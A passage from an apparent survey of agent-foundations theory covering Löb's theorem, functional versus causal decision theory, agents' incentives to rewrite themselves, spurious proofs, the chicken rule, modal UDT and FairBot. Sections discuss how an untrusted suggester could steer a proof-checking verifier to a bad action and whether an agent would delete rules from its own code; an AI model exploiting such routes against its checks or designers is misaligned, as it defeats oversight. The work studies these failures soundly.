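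Chocolate is an easy goal in one respect, because every program must say yes as soon as someone asks. Suppose instead that a program counts as good* if it presses the button now, or hands over to a successor that is provably good*. Consider a program W that always hands over to a copy of itself. For W, the definition becomes:

W is good* exactly if □(W is good*).

This is Henkin's sentence, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem. W is therefore provably good*, even though it never presses the button. Payor's change is safe for goals that a program can fail at a definite step, but it again allows endless delay when a task only has to happen eventually.

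The table compares the repairs with the four requirements.

| Repair | Indefinite tiling | Quantified belief | Reflective trust | Naturalistic trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's sequence | Yes | For proofs in later theories | For proofs in later theories | For machines using later theories |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence | Yes | As above, for "every n" statements only | As above, for "every n" statements only | As above, for "every n" statements only |
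| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | At the cost of one step of κ | At the cost of one step of κ | At the cost of one step of κ |
| Weaver's assertibility | Yes, with nonstandard numbers | For choosing actions | For choosing actions | For choosing actions |
| Payor's good* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Slepnev's step rule | Yes | No | No | No |

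## Functional decision theory and the wish to rewrite oneself

Even if one of these repairs lets an agent trust whatever a successor of its own design will prove, the agent's decision theory may still lead it to prefer a successor with a different decision theory. The agent would then abandon its design for a reason unrelated to Löb's theorem. Both standard decision theories lead to this outcome in some simple cases.

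### Three ways to imagine an action

Causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) all tell an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility. They differ in what the agent should imagine when it asks how well an action would turn out. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, V is the utility of the outcome, E is an average weighted by the agent's beliefs, and x is everything the agent has observed. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

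- E(V | Obs = x, Act = a) under EDT,
- E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x) under CDT,
- E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) under FDT.

The vertical bar means "given that". An EDT agent treats its action as evidence. It considers what it would expect if it learned that it had taken the action, so it takes into account every correlation between the action and the rest of the world.

A CDT agent uses the do operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about interventions. In a graph with arrows from causes to effects, the agent sets its action to a, recalculates everything downstream of the action, and leaves the rest unchanged. Similarly, moving a barometer's needle by hand changes the reading but not the weather, even though the reading is normally good evidence about the weather.

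FDT applies the same operator to a different variable, FDT(P, G, x), which stands for the output of the agent's own decision function when it is run on the agent's beliefs P, its graph G and x. The agent can name this output without knowing its value, much as a formula can refer to its own code number. Setting the variable to the value a changes the agent's action and everything else that depends on the same output.

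### Two calculators

A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo each compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be almost certain that the other also shows 7336, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, which means that the behaviour of both calculators depends on the same function, with or without a causal link between them. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris.

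An agent's decision function is like the sum, and an accurate forecast by someone who has studied how the agent decides is like the second display. So when an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, it imagines a different forecast too. It must therefore suppose something mathematically false, since a function has only one output for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to do this and take the graph G as given.

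### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chose, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise she left it empty.

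An EDT agent that learned it had taken only box B would be 99 percent sure of finding the million. It compares:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The FDT agent takes only box B. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to box B being full. The predictor has already left, so p is the same whatever the agent does. Taking only box B is worth p × 1,000,000 dollars in expectation, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more. The CDT agent therefore takes both, as the predictor expected, and usually leaves with $1,000.

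The FDT agent gets the same two figures as the EDT agent and also takes one box, but it gets them because the forecast depends on its decision function, whereas the EDT agent would have used any correlation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) separates the two rules with a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either there are no termites and she will pay on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay.

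Once the letter has come, paying would mean that she has no termites. An EDT agent pays because that would be excellent news. CDT and FDT agents refuse because the termites don't depend on the decision. People who are disposed to pay have termites just as often as anyone else, and they also lose $1,000 whenever they have no termites.

### Rewriting before the prediction and after it

Suppose the CDT agent hears about Newcomb's problem a day before the predictor examines the agent. It can foresee that it will take both boxes and that the predictor will expect this, so it will get $11,000 on average if it stays as it is. If it rewrites itself to take one box, the predictor will study the new code and probably fill box B. The rewrite causes this in the ordinary sense, so by CDT's own formula rewriting is worth $990,000, and the agent would pay up to the difference of $979,000 to do it.

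The new version is not an FDT agent, however. Suppose one predictor scanned the agent on Monday, the agent rewrote itself on Tuesday, and a second predictor scanned it on Wednesday. The rewrite could affect only what the second predictor saw, so the new version takes both boxes from the first predictor and only one from the second. An agent that had used FDT all along would take only one box from each. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, by CDT's standards an agent should stop using CDT in future problems but keep using it in those already under way.

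The same division applies to copies. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents with the same way of reasoning each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, but either one gains an extra $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does. Two CDT agents defect. The rewritten agent would cooperate with copies of itself made after the rewrite but defect against one made the day before it.

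### Parfit's hitchhiker

An EDT agent has no need to rewrite itself for Newcomb's problem, since it takes one box anyway, but it does have a reason to rewrite itself in a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

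Once in the city, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent sees any reason to pay, because the rescue has already happened. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. If the driver's 1% error rate is the same for both kinds of agent, one that would pay loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while one that would not pay loses $990,000. While still in the desert, both the CDT agent and the EDT agent would therefore choose to install a successor that pays.

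An FDT agent pays without rewriting itself. It considers the output of its function on the input "I am in the city", and the driver's judgement depends on that same output. When the agent imagines refusing, it therefore imagines that it is probably still in the desert, even though it can see the city around it.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newcomb's problem has the same structure if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B only for agents who would leave box A behind after seeing that both are full. Many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because it takes just one box only if it can't see what box B contains.

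### Paying for a coin toss that went the other way

The hitchhiker gets a lift for the $1,000, but in a problem called counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays gets nothing in return. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $10. On tails, she gives the agent $100 if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and she asks for the $10.

Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, while one that would refuse has an expected gain of zero. After heads, an agent that updates on the result assigns tails a probability of zero, so it sees paying as a $10 loss and refuses. CDT and EDT both update this way.

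An agent that uses timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky published in 2010, also refuses to pay. It chooses the output of its decision function, which is enough for it to one-box in Newcomb's problem, but here it refuses because it first updates on heads. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, omits the update, so an agent that uses it pays.

Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of UDT, and the 2017 formula supports this because the observation x appears only in the name of the decision function and the beliefs P are not updated on it. An agent that sees heads considers what would follow if FDT(P, G, heads) were "pay". It averages over both outcomes of the coin, finds an expected gain of $45, and pays.

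This formula still selects one action for one observation. In two notes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that selects a whole policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. They set it aside because, as far as they can tell, it makes a difference only in some problems with several agents. For example, suppose one copy of an agent sees the number 1, another copy sees 2, and they win only if they press different buttons. The copy that sees 1 can't choose well without assuming what its function outputs for 2. A policy such as "left for 1, right for 2" determines both choices together.

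Any agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself before the coin lands. Timeless decision theory removes the reason CDT agents have to rewrite themselves in Newcomb's problem, but not this one.

### The argument from self-modification

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. Their argument has three premises:

1. A decision rule that recommends its own replacement is defective.
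2. CDT recommends its own replacement in fair problems, whose payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on how it reaches its decisions.
3. FDT does not.

If the premises are true, FDT is better than CDT in that it does not recommend its own replacement. This would not make FDT correct, since a rule of never doing anything would also have this property.

Many decision theorists deny that such a rule is defective, because they accept that irrationality sometimes brings better results. If a billionaire promised a fortune to anyone who sincerely believed tomorrow that 7 is even, a pill that produced this belief might be worth taking, but 7 would still be odd. On this view, Newcomb's predictor rewards a bad choice, and the CDT agent that rewrites itself is like someone who takes the pill. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept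 that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) distinguishes a standard of right action from a procedure for making decisions. The standard in chess is checkmate, but a player who relies only on that will usually lose to one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to acts and to characters separately. It can then be right to defect against a twin and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

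This works well enough for people, who can't change their character at will. It is less helpful for an agent that rewrites itself, because after the rewrite the agent no longer follows CDT, even though CDT might still be the correct standard. Anyone predicting the agent's long-run behavior has to ask which decision rules survive its rewrites, whatever they mean by "rational".

Some of CDT's difficulties are also hard to explain as rewards for irrationality. Soares and Levinstein discuss a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which Death, a perfect predictor, announces that he will come for you tomorrow. You can be in Damascus or Aleppo, and you die if Death has predicted your city correctly. You value your life at $1,000. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin, which even Death can't predict, and use it to pick the city. This gives you an even chance of survival, while without the coin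 you will certainly die. A CDT agent refuses the coin and dies, because it treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, so one city or the other always seems to offer at least an even chance of survival for free.

Schwarz (2018), who had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad answer. If he wanted to build a successful agent, he would keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. An agent with enough pride would rather ruin itself along with a blackmailer than pay, and one that cared about its twin would cooperate with it. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise in a world like ours.

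This may well explain why evolution gave people pride. But pride is a costly solution for an agent that builds a successor to serve its present goal, because a proud successor would spend money on revenge even when no blackmailer was trying to predict it.

### What counts as fair

The argument is limited to fair problems because any decision rule can do badly against someone who punishes its users. If a predictor planned to fine every FDT agent, an FDT agent that found out in time would have good reason to adopt another decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They admit that this definition is informal and give an example that challenges it, in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on actions,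 but the FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win.

Schwarz argues that the definition of a fair problem begs the question. If "depends" refers to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but considers it tailored to FDT.

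This is a serious objection to the claim that FDT agents win more, but a weaker one to the claim that CDT recommends its own replacement. On the day before the prediction, the contents of box B depend causally on what the agent turns itself into, so CDT recommends the rewrite whether or not we call the problem fair. The restriction to fair problems mainly serves to exclude cases in which FDT would recommend a rewrite too.

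Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains more generally that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Sjölander proposes imagining that a whole population adopts a theory, for instance through education, and measuring how well its members would then do. An engineer would want to know this, but it would not persuade Schwarz, who judges a theory by its results across many decision problems, no matter how the agents came to face them.

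### Whether FDT would keep itself

The evidence that FDT does not recommend its own replacement consists of examples. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that FDT is stable in fair problems "so far as we know", and that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival. A general proof would require an exact definition of fairness and an account of what it means for a function to have a different output. In 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched theorems for updateless agents in a more limited setting.

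Schwarz offers a possible counterexample called Procreation. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", he would probably never have been born. Under FDT he therefore has children, and his life is much worse than that of a CDT agent in his position.

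A commenter replied that the story stops making sense when one asks why the father, the grandfather, and so on had children. Schwarz answered that he had meant the match between generations to be only likely, and that he still did not see how FDT agents do better here. He may be right about that, but the case does not show that FDT is unstable. If the father could have rewritten himself too, the son has to suppose that the father would have done so, with the same result as before. FDT then advises against the rewrite, so the son stays miserable.

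### Blackmail and Bomb

Schwarz also finds FDT's advice absurd in much simpler cases. In one, a man would be ruined if an indiscretion of his became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz replies: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

Whether an FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, she demands $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09 percent of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, and the FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. At 0.11 percent, refusing would cost $1,100, so it would pay. If she demands $1, it refuses only when this error rate is below one in a million. Schwarz means his blackmailer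 to be extremely reliable, so his example still holds.

MacAskill raises the stakes in a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

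CDT and EDT agents take Right. An FDT agent takes Left, because if its function outputs "Left", the simulation did the same, and there is almost certainly no bomb. By this reasoning, Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death and Right costs $100, so Left is better unless you value your life at more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. MacAskill objects that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the basic principle that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

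Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that FDT is meant to do well under the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone sees the note. By that measure, someone who takes Left is nearly certain to save $100. Complaining about the bomb is like calling a bet foolish because you lost it, when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in your favour. Demski also thinks that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it.

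MacAskill answered that a prior is a poor guide once you know more. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tried both and preferred hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski agreed, but pointed out that "take the one you turn out to like" is also the best policy by the prior. The best policy by the prior can differ from the best choice given what you now know when someone's forecast of your response affects what you get to see, as in Bomb, or what you would have received had a coin landed the other way, as in counterfactual mugging.

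Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw no bomb in Left, its choice isn't evidence of what you would do on seeing one, and an updateless agent can safely take Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Someone who cares only about their own survival then has a reason to take Right, because a simulation loses nothing by doing so and a real person's life is saved. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". The commenter considered this a problem for advising people, but thought an AI need not have such values.

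For an agent that can rewrite itself, Bomb resembles the earlier cases. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would also choose to become an agent that takes Left, since this would almost certainly save it $100. CDT and FDT disagree about what to do after reading the note, but an agent that could still change its mind then would probably have to pay for Right.

### Which function does a system compute?

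MacAskill's deeper objection is that no physical fact determines which function a calculator computes. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or it may be computing the same sums as ours in a country where a minus sign means "positive". If he is right, there is also no fact about whether a predictor computes the same function as the agent, and FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read the symbols.

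Allowing many readings at once causes another problem. If some process in the US economy happened to match the FDT function under one of them, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its decision.

Demski conceded that this is a big challenge, but replied that he needs such facts anyway, because he thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on what it computes. He added that CDT also takes a causal structure as given, and that one could treat these dependences as part of an agent's subjective model, as many people treat probabilities. Soares and Levinstein also admit that a full version of FDT requires a measure of how similar two algorithms are. Exact copies of a program are the easiest case, because interpreting the symbols in both the same way always gives the same function. The problem gets harder as the predictor's method becomes less like the agent's own.

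In some cases the predictor doesn't model the agent. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might only ask where people come from. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of taking one box never depended on how the predictor works. Demski was less sure that an agent should take one box from such a predictor.

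### How a real predictor might work

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that the right choice depends on the predictor's method. A predictor could sort people into categories and look up how others in each category had chosen. She wouldn't have to be very good, since EDT recommends one box whenever she is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and diet. A predictor there is right 80 percent of the time, perhaps because she has seen church membership lists or bowling scores. Neal argues that you would take both boxes if you knew exactly how your choice came to be linked to her forecast, whatever the details, so you should also take both when you don't know them.

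Neal thinks that a predictor with near-perfect accuracy would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail, and that on a common view of consciousness the simulation would itself be conscious. Someone looking at the boxes then couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the real participant to receive $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Suppose she thinks both equally likely and cares about the real participant's winnings. Taking one box is then better in expectation by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, so in this case CDT recommends it.

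Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer whether the predictor relies on categories such as nationality or simulates the agent's thoughts. If so, Newcomb's problem is weaker evidence that CDT agents would rewrite themselves. A rewrite would not help against a predictor who relies on categories, because it would not change the agent's nationality. If the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, a CDT agent may take one box anyway. Parfit's hitchhiker is a better example, because the driver only has to judge whether the agent is lying, and a rewrite in the desert would make its promise to pay honest.

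But Neal's participants are human, and a predictor with a program's source code may be able to prove what the program will choose without running it. A CDT agent facing such a predictor has no reason to suspect that it is a simulation, so it takes both boxes. If it learns of the predictor in time, it will again pay to rewrite itself.

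## Proofs about one's own decision

A program that can read its own source code can try to prove things about its own choice, just as a predictor can. This suggests an answer to a question Yudkowsky and Soares left open in FDT, namely how an agent should work out what would follow if its decision function gave a different output. The direct method is to search for proofs of statements of the form "if I do a, the result is u", and then take the action with the best result. Vladimir Slepnev turned this method into a precise model of UDT, and *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows when it fails.

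An agent that chooses by proving what each action would lead to can go wrong, because it takes only one action, and every conditional about the others is true because its "if" clause is false. If the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, then "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" and "if I take one box, I get nothing" are both true. An agent that has proved that it won't take an action can therefore prove anything about that action's results.

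### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Let A be the value of the bill it takes and U the amount it ends up with, so U = A. The agent wants only money, and it knows the rules and its own source code. As in the chocolate problem, it can consult an oracle that determines whether PA proves a given statement.

Suppose the agent takes the $10 by default, but takes the $5 if PA proves a statement of this form in which x is greater than y:

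(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y).

One would expect it to take the $10, since the rules make x equal to 5 and y equal to 10. But let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0. PA can carry out the following argument.

1. Suppose PA proves P. Then the agent takes the $5, by its code.
2. It ends up with $5, so A = 5 → U = 5 is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so A = 10 → U = 0 is true, because its first half is false.
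4. So if PA proves P, then P is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error. P is true, but only because the agent acts on the proof of it. Such a proof is called "spurious". More time to think would not help, because the argument is valid. Like the belief that might cure the visitor's rheumatism, the agent's belief in P makes itself true, but it costs the agent $5.

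### What the agent has to know about its search

Only a proof in favour of the $5 can change what this first agent does. Benson-Tilsen analyses a design that treats the actions more evenly. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

Suppose it tries the payoff 5 first for taking the $5, and the payoff 0 first for taking the $10. PA can then argue:

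1. By the rules, A = 5 → U = 5, and PA proves this.
2. So the agent records 5 for taking the $5.
3. Suppose PA proves A = 5. Then it also proves that A is not 10.
4. So it proves A = 10 → U = 0.
5. So the agent records 0 for taking the $10.
6. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5. So if PA proves A = 5, then A = 5.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5, and the agent again takes the worse bill.

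Lines 2 and 5 depend on the order of the search. PA also proves the correct statement A = 10 → U = 10, so line 5 holds only because the agent tries 0 before 10. Line 2 needs a similar assumption. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out that it also proves a spurious statement about taking the $5, and the agent has to know that it will try 5 before it reaches any such statement. Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps cannot always be available. If they were, the agent could prove A = 10 in the same way, and PA would be inconsistent.

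Trying short proofs first is not a reliable precaution against spurious proofs, as Slepnev explains in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The genuine proof about a $10 bill is usually very short, but if the world runs a long calculation before paying out the $10, that proof has to follow the calculation to its end. The spurious proof can skip the calculation, so it stays about as short as before. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent might take the correct bill because of a spurious proof.

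Slepnev's main example is an agent that receives its proofs from a separate program and checks only that they are valid. The program searches for a proof of X, the statement that taking the $5 pays $5 and doing anything else pays no more. If X has a proof, the program finds it and passes it to the agent, the agent takes the $5, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof.

A source that supplies only valid proofs can therefore steer an agent to a bad action. This is a problem for the suggester-verifier design, which relies on a proof checker to make an untrusted suggester harmless. If the verifier bases the fallback's value on whatever PA proves about "if I take the fallback", a suggester could get the agent to abandon a good fallback for a worse action.

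### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy known as playing chicken with the universe. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), in which Slepnev published it, gives the agent three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves it leads to.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

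Suppose PA proved A = 10 → U = 0. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, which gives the actual payoff, so it would prove that A is not 10. By step 1 the agent would then take the $10, making that conclusion false. So if PA is sound, it proves A = 10 → U = 10 but not A = 10 → U = 0, and the agent takes the $10.

The same agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Slepnev writes the world as a program that runs the agent's code twice, once to decide whether to fill box B and once to decide which boxes to pay out. From this program alone, PA proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, and the chicken rule prevents any competing proof. This automates FDT's reasoning, because supposing a different output changes both places where the agent's code runs. The agent does not need a list of those places. If someone scrambles the world program, the agent still succeeds as long as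 PA can prove the scrambled version equivalent to the original.

Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent that searches through payoffs in a known order can be certain of finding the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, only if it starts each search with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. For each action, the agent always records either the true payoff or the first one it tries, because a proof that it will not take the action is also a proof of every payoff for it. If the agent finds a spurious proof of a low payoff, it avoids the action, which makes the proof's conclusion vacuously true. A spurious proof of an enormous payoff would lead the agent to take the action, and the conclusion would then be false. Starting with enormous payoffs is therefore a form of the chicken rule.

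Benson-Tilsen is not happy with this result. The agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and the rule does not carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. It is also unclear whether a UDT agent would delete the rule from its own code if it could, so the remedy may not last in an agent that can modify itself.

The rule also makes it hard for a parent to approve a child. Suppose the child uses the rule and could write any pair of numbers in the two registers. PA cannot prove that the child will not write 5 and 5, because if it did, the rule would make the child write them. If PA is sound, the rule will never actually make the child do this. But a parent that reasons in PA cannot prove that the child will avoid a harmful action if that action is available, so the designer would have to make every harmful action impossible in advance.

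### Starting from the best outcome

A later version, modal UDT, builds the remedy into the order of its search. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves leads to that outcome. In the five-and-ten problem it starts with $10 and might first check whether PA proves A = 5 → U = 10. If PA did, it would also prove that A is not 5, because taking the $5 yields only $5. But the agent would then take the $5, so PA would have proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent therefore moves on to A = 10 → U = 10, finds that PA proves it, and takes the $10.

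Modal UDT gets its name from provability logic, the branch of modal logic in which □ means "it is provable that". An algorithm can decide which formulas of this logic are valid, so an ordinary program can calculate what a modal UDT agent does, even though the agent itself consults an oracle.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with every other agent that provability logic can describe. It covers problems where the outcome provably depends only on the action taken, which is one way to define a fair problem precisely. On any such problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the other agent, provided modal UDT searches for proofs in a theory strong enough to prove what the other agent does and what outcome it gets.

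The condition about strength matters because no single theory is strong enough for every problem. Someone who punishes whatever a copy of the agent does can defeat any one version of modal UDT. The result also fails for some simple problems in which a predictor's action depends on whether a proof about the agent exists. An agent that operates among other provers will meet many such problems.

### Acting at random now and then

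An agent could instead choose at random on rare occasions, so that it never knows its own action for certain. Every action then has some chance of happening. After taking the $10 bill a few times and seeing the results, the agent will have learned that the bill is worth $10.

This works less well when the world contains copies of the agent. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor runs a copy, and that the agent and the copy each depart from their usual choice in 1 percent of cases, independently of each other. If the usual choice is to take both boxes, the predictor fills box B in 1 percent of cases, whatever the agent does this time. The agent compares:

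- one box: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000

If the agent usually takes one box, taking one box yields $990,000 and taking both yields $991,000. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whichever choice is usual, so the random choices make the agent follow CDT. When a commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested using randomness, someone pointed out in reply that the copies would have to make correlated random choices, which is not very realistic in the prisoner's dilemma.

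A rare random act can also have different results from a regular habit. In one version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent pays the driver 999 times in 1,000 and refuses once at random. The agent fully intends to pay, so the driver detects no lie and gives it a lift. When it refuses, it saves $1,000. If it concludes that refusing is better and starts to do so regularly, the driver will leave it in the desert.

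### No agreed account of "if I had done otherwise"

No account of logical counterfactuals is generally accepted. The remedies keep a particular kind of agent from being misled by spurious proofs, but none defines which conditionals about a fixed computation are sensible.

One suggestion in the comments on Slepnev's 2011 post was to call a conditional silly if its shortest proof works by refuting the antecedent or by proving the consequent. The reply was that one can tweak a formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so the test depends on details of the system that are irrelevant to the decision.

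One could also replace the agent in the world program with another program and see what the world program then returns. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives the right answers in simple cases like the five-and-ten problem, but the aim was an agent that can recognise its own copies by deduction. Another commenter on the 2011 post similarly argued that anyone who can already find every instance of the agent in order to replace it has solved the problem.

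### FairBot

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes $5 instead of $10 because finding a proof leads it to take the action that makes the proof's conclusion true. The same mechanism lets two programs cooperate when the proof triggers a different action.

Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code first. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the 1980s, Howard and McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It never loses out to a defector, but two such programs defect against each other if their code differs at all, even by a comment. If two programs instead simulate each other to predict what the other will do, the simulations never end.

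In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, it proves only true statements, so FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. It therefore defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

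Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. By FairBot's code, if PA proves F, then F is true. This implication, □F → F, is itself provable in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves F. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The derivation works even if the two programs are not identical. Let A now be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

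1. □B → A and □A → B, by the two programs' code.
2. So if PA proves both A and B, then both are true.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them.
4. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished 2012 draft. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the question, and that all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs will cooperate because that would be better.

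PA can prove □φ → φ here without any general trust in its own proofs, because FairBot's code makes this one instance true.

The two FairBots cooperate even if they use different programming languages, different ways of coding formulas as numbers, and different theories. In an example from LaVictoire and colleagues, one searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" and the other in PA plus "PA is consistent". They still cooperate, although their theories contradict each other. However, the FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited. It would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, and that program would defect.

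### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues think that seeing this as a virtue comes from treating the programs as people. Their deliberately silly comparison is someone with a cold, who is in a kind of prisoner's dilemma with the virus. The virus could mutate and put them in hospital but almost certainly won't, yet few people would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

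Their PrudentBot cooperates if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, where PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

CooperateBot fails the condition about DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

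PrudentBot needs the stronger theory, PA+1, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but it cannot prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, because that would prove PA's own consistency. PA+1 can prove this. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it could not cooperate even with itself. As with the layers of soundness, a program needs one extra assumption to prove that another program's search fails, but here the assumptions do not run out, because two PrudentBots can use the same pair of theories.

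These agents belong to a more general class, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls modal agents. The actions of any two modal agents follow from provability logic, and Barasz and colleagues wrote a program that calculates who cooperates with whom.

### Proofs of limited length

The FairBot described so far needs an oracle, so no computer could run it. Critch showed that FairBots still cooperate with each other when each searches only proofs of at most k characters, if k is large enough.

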